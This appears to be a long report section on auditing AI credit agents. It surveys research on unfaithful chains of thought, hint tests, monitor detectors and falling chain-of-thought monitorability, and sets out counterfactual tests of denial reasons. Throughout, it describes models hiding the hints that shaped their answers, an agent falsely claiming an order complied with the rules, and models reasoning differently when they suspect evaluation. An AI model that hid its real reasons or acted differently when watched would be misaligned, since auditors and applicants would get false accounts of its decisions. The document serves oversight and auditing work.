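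The check can also miss a factor the agent left out of its stated reasons. If the applicant's home district had influenced the agent's decision, every figure in the table would still be correct. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) found cases in which models' explanations hid the influence of social bias.

### What the timing secures

Suppose an applicant complains four months after her refusal, and the bank asks the model to explain the refusal. The model's input now includes the refusal and perhaps the complaint, so it may give whichever reason is easiest to defend.

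If an agent's rationale is stored before it acts, the bank can't fit that rationale to later events. If the notice to the applicant cites credit history but the stored rationale cites the debt-to-income ratio, an auditor has found a discrepancy that the bank must explain. The bank can also use the rationale to catch a misread figure and correct it before the agent acts on it.

However, an agent may state its reasons before it acts but after it has decided. It may settle on a refusal in its hidden reasoning and then fill in the form to match. The time stamp would be accurate, but the rationale would still have been written to justify a decision already made.

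Siegel and colleagues distinguish whether a model's stated reasons helped cause its answer from whether they accurately describe what caused it. Reasons written after the answer can't have helped cause it, but they can still be accurate. To test accuracy, they inserted a random word into a question, checked whether the answer changed, and looked for the word in the new explanation. In one case, adding "greyish" before "building" changed a model's answer about whether a man was outdoors, but its explanation didn't mention the word.

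Across the 75 models in the study, larger and more capable models gave more faithful explanations on every measure. This pattern may not hold for credit decisions, because the tasks were common-sense language questions and the inserted words rarely changed an answer. The models also tended to be more confident in an answer when they wrote the explanation first. A lender that asks for reasons first may therefore get a more confident decision, but that confidence is not evidence that the stated reasons are accurate.

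### Repairing reasons before the agent acts

A gate can reject an unsupported reason, but an agent can also be made to find and correct its own unsupported reasons. Yuan, Lin and colleagues propose a method for this, called SAVER, in *Verify Before You Commit* (2026). They call its goal "faithful reasoning", but they measure whether the available information supports each step, which is evidence support as this report uses the term.

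In SAVER, the model writes four lines of reasoning from different starting points, such as listing its assumptions or collecting evidence. SAVER selects two that differ in structure and checks each step for six faults, including missing assumptions, circular reasoning and unjustified inferences. The model then rewrites only the faulty steps, and SAVER repeats the check, for up to ten rounds. In one example, the model had estimated an arena's seating capacity at 3,700 from a guessed range of 3,500 to 4,000. The check flagged the guess, and the model replaced it with a figure from a cited source.

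Yuan and colleagues tested SAVER on questions that require facts from several documents. These are the results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on one set of questions, HotpotQA:

| Method | Answers exactly right | Reasoning with no detected fault | Steps with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 38.3% | 24.9% | 27.4% |
| Debate between several agents | 43.1% | 36.7% | 23.9% |
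| SAVER | 43.7% | 81.4% | 9.1% |
| SAVER without the repair step | 44.0% | 33.7% | 37.6% |

The large gain in the third column partly reflects the scoring, because the same auditing procedure guided the repairs and graded the results. In the last two rows, which are more informative, repair more than doubled the share of reasoning without a detected fault but barely changed the share of correct answers. Auditors therefore cannot reliably infer well-supported reasoning from a correct answer, or a better decision from cleaner reasoning.

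Repair is useful to a lender if it replaces a guessed income with a verified one, but it can also make a false reason look better. If the agent declined the invented applicant because of her card use but gave her debt-to-income ratio as the reason, a repair could add the missing policy citation and leave the false reason in place. The bank should keep every draft, because a principal reason that changes between drafts while the decision stays the same is a warning sign.

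### Testing gates in a simulated bank

Khatchadourian tested gates in τ-Knowledge, a simulated bank in which an agent serves customers using a library of 698 documents. The main experiment gave an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 90 tasks, each three times under three arrangements:

- **Structural checks.** Software checked the form of a proposed change, including whether its arguments were valid and whether the required metadata and a policy were present.
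- **Generative gate.** After the same checks, a language model wrote a decision to allow the change, block it or send it for review.
- **Typed-choice gate.** After the same checks, a different model chose one of those three options and returned a probability for each.

The two judging models received the policy, the conversation, the tool results, the proposed change and the agent's written rationale. If a gate withheld a change, including through a "review" decision, the agent could make up to two more proposals.

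| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks failed | Outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural checks | 121 | 139 | 10 |
| Generative gate | 81 | 182 | 7 |
| Typed-choice gate | 70 | 193 | 7 |

The order would not change even if every run with a model-based gate and an unknown outcome had succeeded, since the totals would be 88 for the generative gate and 77 for the typed-choice gate. Two smaller experiments, with a different agent model and a different way of finding documents, brought the total to 1,080 scheduled runs, 1,033 of them with known outcomes. Structural checks alone came first in both. In the main experiment, the typed-choice gate cost about 0.4 cents less per run than the generative gate on tasks with complete cost data. Some of that saving may come from runs that stopped before finishing the work.

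Many of the failures occurred because the case was too long for the gate's input limit, so the model never judged it. With the generative gate, 71 runs ended after a third denial, and in 67 of them all three denials had this cause. The same was true of 57 of the 108 runs that ended this way with the typed-choice gate. A lender with long loan files could have the same problem, and its gate would then deny decisions because of the file's length rather than their merits.

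Khatchadourian calls these comparisons descriptive. The planned statistical test of the two model-based gates required a known outcome for every run, and 13 of the 90 tasks had at least one missing. Each gate also combined a model with its own input handling and retries, so the results can't isolate the effect of the model. A completed task also doesn't prove that every action followed policy, so the gates may have prevented some improper actions as well as useful work.

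In a second test, Khatchadourian examined the judgments directly by writing 108 situations based on six rules, such as the closing date of a referral offer, and asking each gate about every situation three times. The correct answer was to allow the action if the evidence supported it, block it if a rule forbade it, and send it for review if evidence was missing.

| Result | Generative gate | Typed-choice gate |
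|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between repeats | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Decisions that matched the rule | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| Situations judged wrongly all three times | 9 | 46 |
| Allowed although evidence was missing | 6 of 107 | 36 of 108 |
| Allowed although a rule forbade it | 2 of 103 | 0 of 106 |
| Blocked although permitted | 0 of 106 | 40 of 107 |

The more consistent gate was wrong more often, so a bank that tested only whether its gate repeated its answers would have chosen the less accurate one. The typed-choice gate allowed no forbidden actions, but it also blocked many permitted ones. No independent expert checked the expected answers, and the situations were not a sample of real bank work. The results suggest that a firm should write rules in ordinary code wherever it can, and test any model-based gate against cases with known answers.

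### How stated reasons affect a reviewer

A rationale may also influence the reviewer checking it. Khatchadourian tested this with a referral task in which the offer had expired and the correct decision was to block the action. The typed-choice gate allowed the action in 18 of 20 requests that included the agent's rationale, but in only 1 of 20 without it. The generative gate blocked it every time. The experiment covered only this task, and removing the rationale also shortened the input, so it can't establish that the agent's argument caused the gate to allow the action.

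*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with simulated stock trades. Four models reviewed 256 orders from an AI trader, half of which broke a trading rule or exceeded what the account could support. Claude Fable wrongly accepted 6.25% of the bad orders when it saw the rules, the account and the order. When it also saw the trader's reasons and claim of compliance, it wrongly accepted 14.84%. An explicit instruction to check the order cut this to 1.56%, even with the reasons visible. The effects on the other three models were unclear.

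These reviewers were models, so an underwriter might respond differently. But regulators doubt human review because of a similar risk, and the remedy is easy to try. A bank could have reviewers recalculate the debt-to-income ratio and record their own decision before they open the agent's rationale, then compare how many planted errors they catch with and without the rationale.

### Accountability records or compliant-sounding text?

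Supporters of pre-action rationales can argue that an imperfect statement is still useful if it helps to predict what the agent will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models with tasks such as predicting a person's income or diagnosing heart disease. Another model saw one answer and tried to predict the first model's answer to a similar case, both with and without its explanation. They measured the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

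gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those another model wrote for the same answer, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some self-knowledge.

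This is good evidence that stated reasons have some value, but an average gain does not show that the reasons in an individual denial notice are reliable. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the related case wrong. The experiment also varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer but did not report a separate benefit for either order, so it supports stated reasons in general, not specifically those given before the answer.

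Critics can argue that a mandatory rationale teaches an agent to sound compliant. In *ReguSim*, an older model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote that a stock had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band", but still tried to sell at that price and wrote, "The order complies with all regulatory constraints." Zhu and Wang acknowledge that an agent given detailed feedback after each rejection may also learn which wording is accepted.

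The simulator rejected the order despite the claim because it checked the price, not the explanation. Ren and colleagues describe a similar result for a design in which the agent can only propose a financial action and separate software authorises it. An agent with direct access carried out all 36 unauthorised actions in the test, and one with the rules in its prompt carried out 20. The separated design allowed none of the 36 and still approved all eight valid requests. A false statement can help an auditor if the firm stores it next to the order that contradicts it.

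That defence works when software can determine whether the action is allowed. It is weaker for the invented applicant, because her ratio exceeds the limit and the policy permits the refusal whichever factor the agent relied on. The most useful line in the agent's rationale for refusing her may therefore be its prediction that it would approve her with monthly debts of $2,150. The bank can test that prediction, and if the agent still refuses her at that level, the refusal contradicts a dated statement that the bank has on file.

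## How well a chain of thought reflects the decision

An agent writes its chain of thought for its own use, unlike the rationale it gives the bank. A bank that can read the chain of thought might therefore hope to find the real reason for a refusal there, including one the agent left out of its rationale. To check whether the chain of thought reflects the real reason, researchers can plant a hint and see whether the model mentions it, alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, use the reasoning to predict other answers, or read the model's internal calculations. The main experiments use exam questions, puzzles and similar tasks, so their methods transfer to lending more easily than their percentages do.

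### Planting a hint

A researcher can ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model answers B the first time and C the second, the hint probably changed its answer. The researcher then checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. A lender could run a similar test by adding a note to an invented applicant's file saying that a senior underwriter would decline her.

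According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced tests in 2023 of whether a model's explanation mentions the cues that influenced its answer. They found that models followed cues such as an answer credited to an expert, then wrote explanations that never mentioned those cues. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two models that write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain of thought is not necessarily complete.

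Some changes of answer would have happened without the hint, because a model doesn't always repeat itself. In those cases there was no influence to mention, so a fair score has to allow for chance. Take the questions on which the model did not choose the hinted option when it saw no hint. With *k* options per question, let:

- *p* = the share of these questions on which the model switches to the hinted option once it sees the hint;
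- *q* = the share on which it switches to any other option;
- *m* = the share of switches to the hinted option in which the chain of thought mentions the hint's influence.

Leaving aside the model's original answer and the hinted option, *k* − 2 options remain. If chance switches land equally often on every option, each of these receives *q* ÷ (*k* − 2), and the hinted option should receive the same share by chance. Therefore:

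- chance share = *q* ÷ ((*k* − 2) × *p*);
- corrected rate = *m* ÷ (1 − chance share), up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose that on questions with four options, a model switches to the hinted option 30% of the time and to one of the two remaining options 6% of the time, and mentions the hint in 36% of its switches to the hinted option. Chance accounts for 0.06 ÷ (2 × 0.30), or 10%, of the switches to the hinted option, so the corrected rate of mentioning the hint is 0.36 ÷ 0.90, or 40%. The correction becomes unstable when a hint has little effect, because most of the switches are then due to chance.

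The formula fails for a loan decision with only two outcomes, because *k* − 2 is zero. A lender would instead have to run the original file many times to measure how often the agent declines it by chance. If the agent declines the applicant in 10% of runs without the underwriter's note and 40% with it, about a quarter of the refusals with the note would have happened anyway. If 45% of the refusals with the note mention its influence, the corrected rate is 0.45 ÷ 0.75, or 60%.

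### How often newer models mention a hint

In *Lie to Me*, Young repeated the Anthropic test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models came from nine families and had between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Each model answered 498 questions, with six types of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged its influence 39.7% of the time for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

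Models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that appealed to an authority, but only 35.5% of those that pointed to an earlier answer. Loan files often contain similar cues, such as a colleague's recommendation or a previous refusal, and these results suggest that an agent may follow them without saying so.

The rates depend on the method used to judge whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to authority, some of the methods agreed little more often than they would by chance. A lender comparing two vendors' figures therefore needs to know that both used the same method.

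A companion paper, Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), compared the chain of thought with the answer the user sees. It covers 10,506 cases in which the same models gave the wrong answer a hint suggested. Young searched both texts for words linked to the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
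| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Someone who read both the chain of thought and the answer would find some trace of the hint in 88% of cases, compared with 33% for someone who read only the answer. The difference is a rough estimate of what a bank loses when the provider withholds the chain of thought. The loss can be much larger for some models. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest acknowledgement rate in *Lie to Me*, but in 92.5% of its cases here the hint appeared only in the chain of thought. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 answers. So even if tests found that a model's chains of thought were faithful, a bank can't assume that the agent's explanations are too.

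The word search is crude. The list for one type of hint includes "source", and the list for another includes "pattern", so a chain of thought about an energy source could count as mentioning a hint. Chains of thought are long enough to contain many such accidental matches. The search also misses hints that the model describes in other words. The case count includes some wrong answers the models might have given anyway, since Young required only that the answer match the hint, not that it differ from the model's answer without the hint.

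Hint tests also cover only the influences that testers thought to plant. An agent that always mentioned the senior underwriter's note could still leave out the effect of the applicant's home district.

### Changing the reasoning partway through

Another approach tests whether the model uses what it writes. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues altered Claude models' chains of thought by cutting them short, inserting mistakes or rewording them, then checked whether the final answer changed. A model that gives the same answer with half its reasoning removed probably didn't need that half. If an inserted mistake doesn't change the answer, the model either ignored the mistake or corrected it. The effect of these changes varied greatly between tasks, so the results don't support a single conclusion about how faithful a model's reasoning is.

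Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, developed a stricter version. They take a chain of thought that led to a correct answer, change one step, delete everything after it, and make the model continue from there. For the invented applicant, a tester might change "debts over income is 0.44" to "0.34" and let the agent finish. It could respond in three ways:

- it declines her without comment, as if the false figure were not there;
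- it notices that 2,200 ÷ 5,000 is 0.44, corrects the figure and declines her;
- it accepts the false figure, concludes that she is under the 43% limit and approves her.

Only the third response shows that the written figure influenced the decision. Jia and Mu examined 21,238 continuations by Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, and measured how often this kind of error led to a wrong answer.

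| Type of task | Model's usual accuracy | Altered step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions across many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The written reasoning had more influence on tasks the model found harder. In school mathematics, the model reached the right answer without commenting on the error in 94.5% of continuations. The comparison in the table is not quite fair, because Jia and Mu changed numbers in the mathematics problems and statements in the others. To separate the effect of difficulty from the type of change, they also changed numbers in a difficult set of arithmetic problems, where the error carried through to the answer 64.5% of the time, and statements in school mathematics, where it did so 6.5% of the time. Difficulty explained far more of the variation than the type of change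 did.

The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.1-8B, another small model. It was weaker in a small DeepSeek model trained to reason at length, which carried fewer errors through to its answer. Current commercial models have had much more of this training, so the exact rates probably don't apply to them.

The measure of carried-through errors is reliable. Two people independently labelled 500 continuations and agreed every time on whether an error had carried through. It was much harder to tell whether a model had silently ignored an error or openly corrected it. The share of the remaining continuations counted as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the AI judge's instructions.

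For a denial notice, the method's main weakness is that it tests the influence of the written text rather than of the factor the text describes. If the agent still declines the applicant after the tester changes the written ratio to 0.34, it may have recalculated the true ratio internally from the figures in her file. Her ratio could then be the real reason for the refusal even though the sentence about it had no effect. The tester must also be able to edit the model's chain of thought, which a bank can't do if the provider withholds the text.

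### Using the reasoning to predict other answers

An accurate explanation should help a reader predict what the model would do with a different input. Mayne and colleagues found that written explanations improve such predictions on average. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use the same idea to test and train models.

They give a model two related questions. A second model, the simulator, sees the first question with the chain of thought and answer, then predicts the answer to the other question. The chain of thought scores 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. A simulator may guess correctly from its own knowledge, so Hase and Potts also have it predict without the chain of thought:

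benefit = score with the chain of thought − score without it

A benefit of 1 means that the text helped, and −1 means that it misled the simulator into a wrong prediction.

In one version of the test, the two questions differ only in whether they contain a hint. The simulator must detect when the hint changed the answer without raising false alarms when it did not. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because many hints have little effect. One set of hints changed GPT-OSS-120B's answers to exam questions only 16% of the time, so a simulator that always predicted no change would be right 84% of the time. Hase and Potts instead use a measure that is zero if the simulator misses every real influence:

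G-mean = √(share of real influences detected × share of unaffected answers correctly cleared)

Their training method rewards chains of thought that lead a simulator to correct predictions. When a chain of thought misleads the simulator, the model rewrites it to state the hint's influence, then trains on the new version. The training discourages the model from hiding a hint's influence, but not from following the hint. It raised the G-mean for GPT-OSS-120B by about 35 points. Asking for more reasoning or describing the test to the model helped less.

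The gain was only about 2 points on other pairs of questions, where the change was one of substance, such as asking about a different kind of mixture or replacing "most" with "least". Lowering the debts or lengthening the credit history in a loan file seems closer to these changes than to planting a hint. Training on hints that favour an answer also failed to carry over to hints that argue against one. A lender should therefore be cautious if a provider advertises a large improvement in faithfulness measured with one kind of hint.

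Hase and Potts found that larger models were not more faithful before this training, but Siegel and colleagues found that larger models did better on their tests. The two teams used different tasks and measures, and Shanklin and colleagues showed that the choice of measure can reverse a ranking.

### Reading the model's internal activations

All these tests treat the model as a closed box. With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers each layer computes. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes work by Boppana and colleagues (2026), who trained simple detectors on these numbers. They found that models often settle on an answer early in the chain of thought, then continue writing reasoning that no longer affects it. If a lending agent did this, its later paragraphs about the applicant's credit history might not affect the decision.

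Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, present a more detailed method called VERITAS. It works in four steps:

1. Collect pairs of chains of thought for the same question, one faithful and one unfaithful.
2. Use a mathematical tool called a Jacobian lens to translate the activations at each layer into the words the model is inclined to produce.
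3. Find the words that best separate the faithful chains of thought from the unfaithful ones, at each layer and at each stage of the reasoning.
4. Measure how closely a new chain of thought matches these patterns, and have a simple classifier estimate whether it is faithful.

The activations stayed closer to the content of the question in faithful chains of thought, and showed more signs of checking towards the end. In unfaithful ones, words associated with explaining and reporting became dominant earlier.

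Wang and colleagues scored each method by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful chains of thought. Guessing scores about 0.5. Over five sets of questions, VERITAS averaged 0.749 on the model Qwen3 and 0.737 on Llama 3.1, compared with 0.655 and 0.644 for the best alternative. An AI judge that read only Qwen3's chains of thought averaged 0.575, little better than guessing. A compliance officer who judges a chain of thought by whether it is convincing may not do much better, although the study did not test people.

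Even 0.75 is too low to settle an individual case. Suppose that one in ten of an agent's chains of thought is unfaithful, and the detector correctly classifies 75% of both the faithful and the unfaithful ones. Out of 1,000 refusals, it would flag 75 of the 100 unfaithful chains of thought and 225 of the 900 faithful ones. Three quarters of its warnings would be false, and it would miss 25 unfaithful chains of thought. It could still help an auditor choose which files to examine, since a quarter of the flagged files would contain unfaithful reasoning, compared with a tenth of all files.

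The method also needs reliable examples of faithful and unfaithful reasoning to learn from, and access to activations, which providers of hosted models normally keep private. According to *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI Security Institute, simple detectors from this family of techniques are starting to appear in commercial products, but the more advanced methods are not yet mature enough for broad use where safety is critical.

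### Does silence about a hint make a chain of thought useless?

Some researchers think hint tests make chains of thought look less useful than they are. In *Lie to Me*, Young notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that a model's reasoning can be informative even when it is unfaithful. Young attributes a similar argument to Baker and colleagues, who distinguish a chain of thought that exactly mirrors the model's internal computation from one that merely tends to reveal dangerous behaviour. The second kind is enough to monitor for dangerous behaviour.

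A related argument is that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the hint is a professor's opinion, which prompts a model to reconsider option C, and the model then finds a sound argument for C and relies on it. A chain of thought that gave only the argument would be incomplete, but everything in it could be true, and the argument could have helped produce the answer. It would still fail a hint test, but it would pass a test that alters the reasoning if damaging the argument changed the answer.

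Models also seem to leave out some kinds of influence more than others. Young cites tests by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This level of disclosure might be enough for monitoring harmful influences, but it would not be enough for a lender, which has to report the ordinary, legitimate factors behind most refusals.

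The two sides therefore partly disagree about what a chain of thought is for. Someone monitoring an agent for fraud can tolerate many omissions if the chain of thought exposes serious misconduct often enough. A lender writing a denial notice needs the principal reasons for a particular refusal, so a single omission can matter even if everything in the chain of thought is true.

A chain of thought is a better guide to a model's decision when the task is too difficult for the model to do without writing, because the model must then put its intermediate results into the text, where a reader can find them. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers should assume by default that reasoning takes place mainly in a model's internal states, with the text as a partial report. One reason is that these internal states can indicate whether the model's answer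 will be correct before the text has fully set out the reasoning. Another is that researchers have improved models' accuracy by adjusting a few internal features directly, without prompting for a chain of thought. But Wang also finds that written reasoning is more informative on tasks that force the model to set out its steps, or when those steps are tool calls that others can inspect.

### Where a routine credit file falls

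A routine application is probably the kind of case where written reasoning is least dependable. The arithmetic in the invented applicant's case resembles the school mathematics in Jia and Mu's experiment, where even a small model usually reached the right answer regardless of how a step in the reasoning was altered. An agent could decline the applicant without using its written calculation, and its chain of thought could be accurate, incomplete or false.

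A borderline application is harder to classify as easy or difficult. Jia and Mu define difficulty by how often the model gets a task wrong, not by how many steps the task needs. In their tests, altered reasoning steps led to wrong answers 7.5% of the time in high-school psychology and 53.7% of the time in global facts, a subject that depends more on recall than on long calculation. This suggests that written reasoning can also influence a decision when the model is unsure. If an agent approves an applicant in some runs and declines them in others, a phrase such as "the history is also thin" might lead it to decline. The chain of thought would then be part of the cause of the refusal, even if the phrase appeared by chance.

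The chain of thought is more likely to reflect the decision in long fraud investigations. If an agent traces money through 30 accounts, an auditor who alters an intermediate result in its chain of thought could expect the conclusion to change.

None of the experiments described here tested chains of thought on real credit decisions. Agarwal and colleagues used real mortgage applications, but they examined the models' decisions and choice of reason codes, not their chains of thought. A lender can't use published faithfulness rates from exam questions to determine how often its own agent's reasoning is faithful. It would have to test the agent on its own files and measure simple, borderline and complex applications separately, because an average could hide poor results for the routine cases that make up most of the agent's work.

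A lender can also rely less on the chain of thought by requiring the agent to call a calculator for the debt-to-income ratio and a policy tool to compare it with the limit. The execution record would then include both steps. It would show that the agent received the result "44%, above the limit", but not how much weight the agent gave it.

### How monitorability is changing

Monitoring a chain of thought works best when a model needs to write out its reasoning and has little control over what it reveals. In the 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, researchers from several organisations described such monitoring as an opportunity that might not last. They acknowledged that it would miss some misbehaviour, but recommended using it alongside other safety methods. They also urged developers to consider how the way they build models affects how easily a chain of thought can be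 monitored.

Early evidence was fairly encouraging. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly poor at controlling what appeared in their reasoning. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control decreased when models reasoned for longer.

Two months later, the AI Security Institute's *Loss of Oversight* drew on interviews with 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways oversight of AI could weaken. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues called the chain of thought the most informative signal available to monitors, but one under significant pressure. The experts disagreed about how serious some of the threats were. According to the institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, one dispute was whether developers will adopt models that reason entirely in their internal states, which would leave no chain of thought to read.

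Monitorability has fallen even without a new model design. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI acknowledges "decreases in chain-of-thought (CoT) monitorability relative to earlier models". According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI said that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but that this was not intentional.

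Astra can also do more without written reasoning than forecasters expected. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures tasks by how long they take a human, and estimates the length at which a model has a 50% success rate without a chain of thought. For Astra, that length is probably 15 to 40 minutes, although the estimate is uncertain because the model solved nearly everything in the test. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

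OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, November 2026) helps to explain the change. The study examined two abilities that can make models harder to monitor: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Models got better at solving problems without written reasoning when their initial training made them better at predicting text, and with some design changes. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, could increase their control over written reasoning, as could training on text from other models. Wang, Low and colleagues call these abilities "imperfect proxies" for monitorability, since a model may have an ability and rarely use it. They still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable.

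In December the AI Security Institute published results from its own tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to. They still struggled to do this throughout very long chains of thought, and the institute gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. Google DeepMind acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than the previous version.

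A lending agent might reason differently on an obvious test file than on a real application. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew they were being monitored. A bank can reduce this risk by making its test files look like ordinary ones and also sampling chains of thought from live cases.

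Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its answer. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder for other researchers to monitor, for example because training had compressed it, and monitorability improved in all three. The method avoids teaching a model to satisfy a particular monitor because it doesn't train the model against one. However, a chain of thought can carry a lot of information about a decision without naming its cause. For example, if an agent always wrote "high debts" before refusing an applicant because of her card use, a reader could predict these refusals and still give the applicants the wrong reason.

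The AI Security Institute still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. A lender may therefore still learn useful things from its fraud agents' chains of thought, but less from those of its credit agents. The lender should also repeat its tests whenever the provider changes the model, because a newer model may make better lending decisions but write less about how it reached them.

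## Testing decisions and denial reasons by changing the application

A lender can test an agent's stated reasons by changing one input, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the decision or the stated reasons change. This counterfactual test uses only the agent's inputs and outputs, so it works even if the provider withholds the chain of thought or the model never wrote one.

### Changing one factor at a time

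The agent told the bank that it declined the invented applicant because her debt-to-income ratio of 44% exceeds the limit of 43%. In its stored rationale, it also predicted that it would approve her if her monthly debts were $2,150 or less. To test both statements, the bank can replay her case with one factor changed in the application and in the stored tool responses. Suppose it runs each version 20 times and gets these results:

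| Version of the file | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original (44% ratio, 14 months of history, 82% card use) | 20 |
| Monthly debts cut to $2,100, so the ratio is 42% | 20 |
| Credit history lengthened to six years | 18 |
| Card use cut to 30% | 4 |

The effect of a change is the refusal rate on the original file minus the refusal rate on the changed one. Here it is zero for the debts, 10 percentage points for the credit history and 80 points for the card use. The agent's prediction was wrong, and a notice naming only her debt-to-income ratio would be inaccurate. The bank would also discover that the agent had breached its policy by approving a ratio of 44% in 16 of the runs with lower card use.

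The reasons the agent gives in the changed runs are also worth reading. If it refuses her at 42% and still writes that her ratio exceeds 43%, its explanation is false. If it cites her credit history instead, it may be picking whichever weakness is available to justify a refusal it would give anyway.

The bank can also change facts that should make no difference, such as the applicant's home district. If the refusal rate changes, the altered fact influenced the agent, which would probably never mention it in its explanations.

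### When the test misleads

Changing one factor at a time can miss a real reason. Suppose the agent declines anyone who has card use above 80% or less than two years of credit history. The invented applicant has both weaknesses, so the agent still declines her if the bank corrects only one. The test would suggest that neither weakness matters, although the agent would approve her if the bank corrected both.

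The remedy is to test combinations of factors, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Three factors with two values each require eight versions of the file, or 160 runs at 20 runs per version. Ten such factors require 1,024 versions and 20,480 runs. A lender would usually have to limit the test to the stated reasons and a few other likely factors.

Duplicate information causes a similar problem. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a record with two identical indicators of the same missed payments. Removing only one takes away no information, so each seems worthless when tested alone. In a loan file, a missed payment might appear in the list of accounts, in a summary and in the credit score, and a tester has to change all three to measure its effect.

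A change can also produce a file that no real applicant could have. Sudjianto and Burakov treat card balance, card limit and card use as one block, because the first two determine the third. Suppose the invented applicant owes $8,200 on cards with total limits of $10,000. If the bank lowers her card use to 30% by cutting the balance, her monthly payments should fall too, which changes her debt-to-income ratio. If it raises her limits instead, they must reach about $27,300, which would be unusual for someone with 14 months of credit history. An agent may decline her because of such an oddity, or because the application doesn't match the credit file.

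Random variation can also mislead testers. If an agent declines a file 90% of the time, two runs on the same file will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A tester who ran the original and the changed file once each could easily mistake this for an effect of the change. Even 20 runs of each may be too few. If the agent declines the original 18 times and the changed version 14 times, the measured effect is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 44. With 100 runs of each and the same rates, it would run from about 9 to 31.

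Testing more factors produces more false alarms. If ten harmless factors are each tested separately at the usual 5% level, at least one will appear to matter about 40% of the time. The bank should repeat any surprising result on fresh runs. It should also alternate runs of the original and changed files, so that a busy server does not affect one more than the other.

Finally, the size of an effect depends on how far the tester moves each factor. In the table above, the bank lowered the debts on her application by only $100 but her card use by 52 percentage points. Those changes are enough to show that the stated reason was wrong, but ranking her weaknesses fairly requires a common standard, such as the record of an applicant the lender would have approved.

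### How a lender picks reasons from a scored model

Lenders that use conventional scored models already face this ranking problem. Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed a solution in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The method compares the declined applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would approve, then divides the difference between their scores among the factors. The score is the log-odds of default, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the predicted probability of default, so a higher score is worse.

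If the factors simply add up, each one's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two applicants' values. When two factors interact, the effect of one depends on the other. Write *f*(D, A) for the score of a file with the declined applicant's value for factor 1 and the approved applicant's value for factor 2. Then:

contribution of factor 1 = ½ × {[*f*(D, D) − *f*(A, D)] + [*f*(D, A) − *f*(A, A)]}

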